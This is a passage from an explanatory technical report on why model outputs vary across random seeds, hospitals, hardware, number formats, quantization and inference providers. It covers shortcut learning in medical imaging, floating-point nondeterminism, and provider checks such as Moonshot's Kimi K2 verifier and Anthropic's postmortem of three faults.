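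D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between necessary and optional shortcuts. If a shortcut adds information that the image does not otherwise contain, the model with the best held-out score has to use it, so a new seed will not help. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. When the image alone is enough for a good answer, the shortcut is optional, and a different seed can produce a model that relies on it less.

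Their experiment with hospital records is an example of the optional kind. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that are not needed for the diagnosis. These changes affect traces of hospital routine more than information about the patient's health, although the removed tests carry some medical information. Fifteen models with similar held-out scores (34.6 to 36.6 on the researchers' scale) got worse by different amounts. The changes affected one model far more than another that differed only in its random seed. Most of the decisions that changed in one of these two models were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

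The random seed had a similar effect on language models. One hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, were adapted to judge how similar two sentences are. They all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but the correlation between their associations of gender with jobs and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The best-known evidence of shortcuts in medical images comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from inpatients too unwell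 to go to the radiology department, and the program that labelled them also applied the label when a radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained to identify the source of an image was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. There were others, since on average nearly three-quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The researchers later found that the two used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the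 emergency department (32.8%), so even a model for a single hospital could use the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

A pneumonia model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. But ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. This is because in nearly three out of four pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH.

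In Indiana the same model's AUC was 0.815, much lower than on the combined data. Most of that gap exists because the combined score was inflated, and there is little sign that the model recognised pneumonia less well in Indiana. Within each training hospital, where knowing the hospital could not help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Models trained on either hospital alone scored lower than this model in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756).

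Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
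| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the score on the training hospitals, while the score in Indiana appeared to fall. When the hospital did not predict pneumonia at all, the two scores were almost equal. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and each score there is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

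### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took all the positive images from one source and all the negatives from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis exactly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what the models relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, many of them cut from figures in scientific articles, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second came from Spain's Valencia region, with negative images from one hospital and positive images from several.

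DeGrave and colleagues report that the models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset. When each model was tested on the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their apparent skill. Simpler networks did no better. It also didn't help to count as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

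The researchers edited images to confirm that particular features caused the errors. When they swapped the letters marking the left or right side of the body between two images, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. In another COVID-negative image, they moved the shoulders to the upper corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, and the estimate rose but stayed below 1%.

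Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. A model can estimate a patient's sex from an X-ray at any site, and if more men than women have the disease at both the old and the new hospital, that estimate will improve its predictions at both. The model would then do well in external validation partly because it used sex rather than signs of the disease. To detect such shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining which parts of an image a model uses, as well as testing it on outside data.

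In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that researchers had published directions for making their models but not the models themselves, so his team audited reconstructions. He added that randomness in training can produce "a whole range of models" from the same directions, so the team audited hundreds of versions. Poor results persisted across them, which makes the way the data were assembled a more likely cause than chance in training.

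Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether models could tell positive from negative X-rays by sharpness or contrast alone. The models succeeded on COVIDx, an open dataset put together by computer scientists, but not on three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, was the source of the positive images in DeGrave's Spanish dataset. This result is compatible with DeGrave's, because DeGrave and his colleagues took their negative images from elsewhere, and sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible shortcuts. Chest X-ray models still have difficulty with images from other institutions, according to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026).

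### From the laboratory to everyday use

A large spread in results on artificially altered images, such as pixelated photographs, need not mean a large spread when a device moves to another clinic, and D'Amour's results partly support this objection. The researchers altered the images at the strongest setting available. On ObjectNet, whose photographs are real, the copies of ResNet-50 varied only about twice as much as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and the copies of BiT about five times as much. Since results on one stress test were a poor guide to results on another, there is no particular reason to expect them to predict performance at a clinic.

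But models with similar accuracy can still differ on many individual answers, as the five phones did. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs and 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a much larger effect on real data, in this case recorded speech. Researchers adapted a speech-recognition language model six times with different seeds. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. All six runs had the same starting values, so the differences came only from the order of the data and from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

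Harder recordings would by themselves increase the spread, so the researchers divided the standard deviation between seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard LibriSpeech recordings and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that the change of collection mattered more than difficulty. The model with the lowest error on the easy LibriSpeech recordings had the highest error on Common Voice, though with six models this could be a coincidence.

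In other cases the seed matters less than the new conditions. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) concerns small models that use a language model's internal numbers to estimate how reliable its answer is. Their results varied more between seeds as the new data differed more from the training data, but declined in the same overall pattern for every seed. Özcan and Allaf's results for different X-ray machines were similarly stable.

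None of these experiments tested the retrained models in everyday use, so they do not show how often a device's failure at a real site depends on the seed. Devices from different makers could vary more than these figures suggest, because makers also differ in network design, training schedule and data preparation, most of which D'Amour and colleagues held constant. They advise developers to design stress tests for the requirements of each application rather than rely on a standard set.

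### Choosing among equally good models

If many models have nearly the same error on held-out data, a developer can add another requirement without losing much accuracy. The kidney model performed just as well on held-out data after the researchers removed the time of day from its inputs. Cidon's stability training adds another such requirement. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging many models, a common way to raise accuracy, may work less well in new conditions than using one well-chosen model if some of the averaged models handle those conditions badly.

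A requirement can also introduce errors. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray, so that a model can be trained on images of the disease without the findings that usually accompany it. Training on these images corrected most of the shortcuts the researchers tested. However, each edited image gained only one disease, and the model then tended to miss a disease when another was present. On images from two outside sources, models trained on much more data still did better.

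Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much stronger the evidence must be in medical imaging when this variation is counted as a source of uncertainty. On the pixelated photographs, the difference between two copies of ResNet-50 has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a three-point lead for a new design after one training run would be very weak evidence that the design is better.

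D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test result as applying only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. If a maker retrains a device, even with the same program and data, an earlier result on an unfamiliar camera may no longer hold, although accuracy on held-out data is unchanged.

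## Processors, compilers and number formats

Running the same trained model on another processor can change its outputs. The processor, the compiler that translates the model for it, and the number format all affect the arithmetic. The effect is usually too small to change an image classifier's answer, but it can be large when the compiler has a fault, when a model writes long texts, or when a maker reduces the precision of the model's numbers to fit a small chip.

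### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Every addition rounds its result to that number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with an imaginary computer that keeps only one digit and has to work out 7 + 4 − 5:

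- (7 + 4) − 5: the sum 11 rounds to 10, and 10 − 5 = 5.
- 7 + (4 − 5): the bracket gives −1, and 7 − 1 = 6.

Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps between two and three. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1. FP32 gives the same total in either order.

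### One model on 75 machines

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image-recognition models on 75 machines, 64 with ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 with graphics processors (GPUs). Given the same model and input, the machines produced up to 26 different output vectors, the lists of probabilities from which a classifier takes its answer.

On CPUs, part of the variation came from vector width, the number of values the chip handles in one instruction. A 256-bit unit adds eight 32-bit numbers at a time and a 512-bit unit adds sixteen, so they form different partial sums. The number of cores, the parts of a chip that work in parallel, also matters because the software divides the additions among them. Nine Intel and AMD chip designs gave five different outputs with two cores each, but only three with 16 cores, because each core's share of the work was then too small for the wide instructions.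 Each CPU gave exactly the same result when it repeated the computation.

On the GPUs, 39 of the 99 outputs were not repeatable. The cause was convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. Several algorithms compute it, and they would give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. TensorFlow, the framework in these experiments, timed each algorithm once, just before the first image, and used the fastest. A brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which one it chose. In 33 runs on the same data, one GPU used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

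These deviations rarely changed a label on natural images. This is consistent with Cidon's test, in which five phones produced the same answers from identical PNG files. However, Schlögl and colleagues had earlier constructed images that get different labels on different hardware, so an attacker could exploit the deviations.

Changing the number format helped only partly. On the CPUs, one model gave nine different outputs with 32-bit numbers, four with 64-bit numbers and three with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit format rounds away many small differences, but it was hard to predict which machines would then give the same output. TensorFlow has a setting that stops it from choosing algorithms by speed. This makes results on a single GPU more repeatable, but different GPUs support different algorithms and can still give different outputs.

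### Accelerators from five makers

Faulty software can cause much larger differences than rounding. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults by differential testing, which means giving several implementations the same input and investigating every disagreement. They assembled 100,000 artificial models from parts of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on chips from five makers. They counted two outputs as equal if every pair of corresponding numbers satisfied

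|*O*₁ − *O*₂| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*O*₂|.

For an output near 10, this allows a difference of 0.0015. On the 87,840 models that ran on all five chips, agreement with NVIDIA's H200 was as follows.

| Chip | Models that agreed with NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 99.8% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 99.6% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 95% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 86% |

Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations in Huawei's software and 11 in Apple's. On the Apple chip, for example, the operation that adds padding around the edge of a data block overwrote existing data when the padding was very large. Chips also handle invalid calculations differently. When a program divides a positive whole number by zero, NVIDIA's chip returns 4,294,967,295, Apple's returns 0, and AMD's returns the original number plus one.

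Some of these differences hide errors. Apple's software sometimes replaced NaN, the marker for an invalid result, with zero, so later steps continued normally. AMD's chip reported about 1,700 fewer attempts to read beyond the end of a data block than NVIDIA's. Many models that NVIDIA's chip stopped ran to the end on AMD's and produced outputs that could pass as correct.

Compilers can also introduce faults. A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or reorder operations to save time. Wen and colleagues took 77,291 models whose outputs had agreed on all five chips and ran them again with the two compilers in PyTorch, a widely used framework. On the Apple and Huawei chips, the outputs of up to about 1.1% of the models changed, mostly by a wide margin, and about 2% of the models failed to compile with the newer compiler. The NVIDIA and AMD chips had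 the fewest inconsistencies. Compiler faults also occur in established services, and one at Anthropic affected some of its Claude models in 2025.

None of these percentages is an error rate for real devices. Wen and colleagues joined random pieces of models until each had about 1,000 operations, then replaced some operations with similar ones. The resulting models were not trained for any task, so they had no right or wrong answers. The inputs were random numbers, which probably cause invalid calculations more often than ordinary photographs or text do in a trained model. A long random chain of operations is also more likely than a real model to include a faulty operation, and most of the faulty ones on the Huawei chip are used only for training.

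Differences within the tolerance can also matter. If a model scores two answers at 0.5002 and 0.4998, a change within the tolerance can reverse their ranking. The method is good at finding faults, but a buyer who wants an error rate has to run the actual model on realistic inputs.

### Why small differences grow in long texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then computes every later token from a different text.

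Longer answers are more likely to contain a token changed by rounding. If rounding changes one token in a thousand, the chance of at least one change is 1% in a ten-token answer, 63% in a 1,000-token answer and almost 100% in a 10,000-token answer.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small language models, including two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The table gives the results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

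| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length | Problems on which the texts differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 100% |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 100% |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

FP16 also has 16 bits, but it keeps three more binary digits than BF16 and covers a smaller range of sizes.

Each of the competition's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the figure of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the texts differed for 99.6% of the problems, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, so most of the changed texts evidently still led to the same result. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points on the competition, though their answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens rather than 32,768.

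There is little sign that any set-up made the models worse on average. Yuan and colleagues also had the models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the results of 64 attempts at each competition problem. Average accuracy varied by less than one point between set-ups, and by about as much with FP32 as with BF16. Random token choice alone could explain that much variation. But a user who asks a question only once gets one answer, which can depend on the hardware.

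Computing in FP32 removes most of the variation but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's numbers in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of its answers diverged.

### How other users' requests change an answer

In a cloud service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at the time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason a server gives different answers to the same question at temperature zero. Many engineers, including Yuan and colleagues, had attributed the differences to the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a GPU finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the usual operations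 of a language model do not depend on that order. For example, repeating a matrix multiplication with the same data on the same GPU gives exactly the same result.

The result changes with the batch size, because the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. With a large batch, a GPU can give each core complete sums to calculate. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds the parts afterwards. Yuan's measurements remain valid under this explanation, because the 12 set-ups differed in batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs, all of which can change the order.

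Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

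The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 one time and into a different number of parts the next. The revised software always uses parts of 256 terms, so it splits the same sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

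The fix slows processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary version of vLLM, a common program for running language models on servers. They took 55 seconds with the first revised version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second serving program, SGLang, adopted the approach. The fix does not make different GPU types produce the same results, since the fixed order may differ between them.

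Even on a single machine, factors other than batch size can change outputs. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, restarted vLLM with identical settings and found that some outputs changed. They cite a fault report that traces a similar case to software timing several routines at start-up and keeping the fastest, much as TensorFlow did with convolution.

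### Shorter numbers

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A common 8-bit method, INT8, replaces each number *x* with a whole number *q* between −127 and 127:

*q* = round(*x* / *s*), where *s* = max|*x*| / 127.

If the largest value in a layer is 6.35, the step *s* is 0.05, and 0.51 and 0.49 both round to 0.50. A single outlier of 63.5 would raise the step to 0.5 and round every value below 0.25 to zero. Developers often estimate a layer's largest values by running a small sample of inputs through the model, a process called calibration.

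Quantization is often part of conversion, in which a program translates a model from the framework used for training to the software that runs it on a phone or server. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four such programs and compared every answer with the original model's. When the programs kept strictly to 32-bit floating point (FP32), all 34 conversions gave the same answers as the originals. But TensorRT, NVIDIA's converter, rounds some numbers to fewer bits by default, even when the format is nominally FP32, and this changed nine of 7,854 answers from one model.

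INT8 had much larger effects. The table shows the share of answers that changed, followed in brackets by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Converter | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 26.5% (−13.8) | 72.9% (−59.7) | 4.1% (−0.2) |
| TensorRT | 73.1% (−55.4) | 98.1% (−84.3) | 8.1% (−1.9) |
| ExecuTorch | 10.2% (−2.6) | 17.0% (−9.3) | 2.5% (−0.5) |
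| LiteRT | 10.7% (−2.8) | 17.4% (−9.6) | 2.4% (−0.4) |

Any accuracy test would reveal the damage to MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two networks designed to be small. The changes in ResNet-50 are easier to miss because the ONNX Runtime version corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. About a hundred other answers changed from one wrong label to another.

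Rane used each program's documented method, and careful tuning would probably reduce the losses. The choice of calibration images also affects a model's answers. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50, each calibrated with a different set of 256 images, differed on 3.4% of answers. A maker that repeats the conversion for an update with different calibration images could therefore change nearly as many answers as the original quantization did.

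Quantized models can give different answers on different processors, even though integer addition is exact in any order. Shin (2026), whose experiment Rane summarises, ran one INT8 model on seven classes of hardware and got identical answers only where two of them used the same integer routine. This is probably because the routines also have to round their sums back to eight bits, and can do so differently. By contrast, Schlögl and colleagues mention a report that integer arithmetic removes all deviations.

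### Why gains and losses cancel

Random disturbances can turn as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even when most answers were right to begin with. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues, explains that a model usually prefers its right answers by a wide margin and its wrong ones by a narrow margin, so wrong answers change more often. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If 2% of the right answers change, it loses 16. If 20% of the wrong answers change and 40% of those become right, it gains 16. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 56 answers are different.

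*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns the idea of a margin into a formula for reward models, which score the answers of other models. If *m* is the difference between two scores, and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance that the preferred answer changes is

Φ(−|*m*| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of one σ and 2% for a margin of two. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changes had margins below two σ. The formula works less well for language models that write out their judgements. One of these changed 6.37% of its decisions after 4-bit rounding, while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

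Rane's results also suggest that narrow margins don't always predict which answers will change. They predicted the changes well in ResNet-50, but in the two badly damaged networks many confident answers changed too.

### How large the effect is in language models

Comparisons of a quantized model with its original often involve a different server or serving program as well. To separate these effects, Blagojevich and Sunderland used two models that choose one option from a fixed list, for example to classify the purpose of a customer's message. They changed one thing at a time and counted how many of 2,400 decisions differed.

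| What changed | Model with 9 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, same settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving program | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Routine for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

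Using 4-bit numbers had a clearly larger effect than any change without quantization. The smallest 8-bit effect was not clearly larger, as it changed 21 decisions in the smaller model and the least stable restart changed 20. That restart was of a 4-bit version, so quantization may itself make a server less repeatable. All the measurements come from one type of machine.

On a full set of 31,275 questions, 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right in one 4-bit version of the larger model, a net loss of six correct answers. Free text is more sensitive to such changes than multiple-choice answers are. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Chen (2026) that replaced only the routine for multiplying 8-bit matrices in vLLM. Each routine reproduced its own output exactly, but the original and the replacement never produced the same text.

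Some instability after quantization may simply reflect lower accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) examined how often small language models change their answer when the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered. Quantized models changed their answers more often than the original, but no more often than the original would if enough of its answers were replaced with random guesses to produce the same drop in accuracy. Lower accuracy cannot explain the results for ResNet-50 or the larger decision model, because their accuracy hardly fell.

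Many changes occur near ties, so a maker can look for them there. Before any conversion, Rane chose the 200 images on which the original model's two best answers were closest. All 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the main test also changed at least one answer on these 200 images, while the exact FP32 conversions changed none. A random set of 200 images caught 95% of the 40 versions but contained far fewer changed answers. For example, the LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed 51 answers on the borderline images and 10 on the random ones. However, Rane ran the two converters meant for phones on desktop-type processors, and a phone's chip may round differently.

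## One language model served by different providers

Most people use large language models through an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained numbers), many providers can offer that model. Each provider chooses its own serving software, settings and number format, so the same model's answers can differ noticeably between providers.

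In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, running the test 32 times through each of eleven providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers scored 93.3%, Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells compressed models, so it probably did not serve the same weights. The largest gap among the other ten was 13.3 points, or four of the competition's 30 problems.

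Azure scored low because it ran an old version of the serving program vLLM that ignored the "reasoning effort" setting in each request, so the model reasoned at medium effort when the testers had asked for high. After Azure updated the program, its score rose to 93.3%. Groq's score rose to the same level after the first test. Amazon's was 80.0% in the updated results, and Willison had found no explanation for it.

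### What a provider sets around the weights

A language model continues a single string of text, so a chat template joins the messages in a chat into one string, with special markers between them. The model learned one layout in training. If the provider's string lacks the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Smaller differences are easy to overlook. The default template for Meta's Llama 3.1 included the current date, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found from token counts that providers were using the older Llama 3 template. Providers can also add their own hidden instructions to every request.

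Two sampling settings control how the model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the temperature *T* converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the model picks the most probable token more often. A cut-off called top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, and removes the rest. At temperature 1, a cut-off of 0.95 keeps all three tokens, while a cut-off of 0.9 removes the least probable one. A provider that ignores these settings or uses different defaults changes every answer at least slightly, and some completely.

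Many models can call tools, such as a web search or a calendar. The model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed notation, and a program called a parser extracts them so that the customer's software can run the tool. A parser written for a slightly different notation may discard a valid call. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, a test record for the company's serving software, sorts failed calls by their likely cause. Raw notation in the reply suggests a parser fault, while a readable reply that does not carry out the requested steps suggests a fault in the model. In some cases, the cause is unclear until an engineer reads the full exchange.

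Providers also limit how many tokens a model can take in (the context limit) and how many it can write. An output limit that is too low cuts off a long chain of reasoning before it reaches a result. If a conversation outgrows the context limit, the software has to drop or summarise earlier messages, and the model loses information. The number format causes the rounding and quantization effects already described. Routing software decides which server handles a request, and servers within one company can differ in all these settings.

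### Moonshot's checks on rival hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them through its own API, which lets other programs send requests to the models. It noticed that Kimi K2's performance varied between other providers, and published the K2 Vendor Verifier to test their tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adapted version with 2,000 requests, half of the original set. For each request, the dataset records whether the model called a tool when run through Moonshot's API.

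The main measure, trigger similarity, compares the provider's decisions with that record. Let *TP* be the number of requests on which both called a tool, *FP* the number on which only the provider did, and *FN* the number on which only Moonshot's API did. Then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Moonshot's rough threshold for an acceptable provider is an F1 of 0.73. In one run, its own API called a tool on 1,286 of 4,000 requests, so a provider that called a tool on every request would score 0.49. The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's tool calls that match the format declared for the tool. For example, a search tool may require a list of queries, and a call without one fails.

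Trigger similarity measures agreement with Moonshot's API, so a provider that made better decisions than the API would lose points for them. Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), presents the test as a guide to choosing a provider and advertises the official API as making better tool calls. The test is public, though, so providers can run it themselves and dispute the results.

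Moonshot extended the checks with a new six-part verifier in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users of an earlier model had reported odd benchmark scores, many of which came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a cut-off of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The company then found wide differences between its API and other providers on another benchmark, but gives no figures.

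| Test | Task | Fault it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Checks of the sampling settings | Settings that the provider does not enforce |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, about five minutes | Broken handling of images |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Faults in stored results for earlier tokens, and damage from quantization |
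| K2VV ToolCall | Decisions to call tools, and the format of the calls | Missed, unwanted or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Errors that build up over many steps |

A provider has to pass the pre-verification before the other tests start. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot has not published the SWE-Bench part, because it depends on a separate protected environment for running code.

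### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results. On the 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls through Moonshot's API, all in the correct format, and 248 on vLLM, of which 218 were valid.

Most of the missing calls came out as ordinary text. The engineer built the input string separately with Kimi's own template and sent it to a simpler vLLM interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the cause was the way vLLM used the template. Kimi's template needed an option that adds the marker for the model's turn, but it accepted this option through a catch-all for extra settings instead of declaring it by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only declared options, so it dropped this one without an error message. Each program followed its own rules, and the fault arose only when they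 ran together. Moonshot then declared the option by name, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that lets standard options through.

Other errors appeared in conversations with earlier tool calls. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a structured list. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list's programming code into the model's input. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

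The parser also rejected some usable calls. Kimi labels each call with the word "functions", a dot, the tool's name and a number. When the conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes copied their format and left out "functions" and the dot. The parser tried to split the label at the dot and discarded the call when there wasn't one. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming all old labels before the model reads them. The engineer recommended that other providers do the same.

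After the fixes, the model on vLLM made 1,325 tool calls, with a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%. This gives

F1 = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 0.836.

Only 1,007 of the calls were valid, a schema accuracy of 76.0%. (Elsewhere the same account gives 971.) An F1 of 0.836 would pass Moonshot's threshold even though about one call in four was unusable, so a buyer needs both measures. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, so part of the model's reputation for reliable tool calls came from software that Moonshot had not published with the weights.

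### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults of this kind also occur when a developer controls the whole service. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs them on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

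| Fault | Models | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, on all services by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

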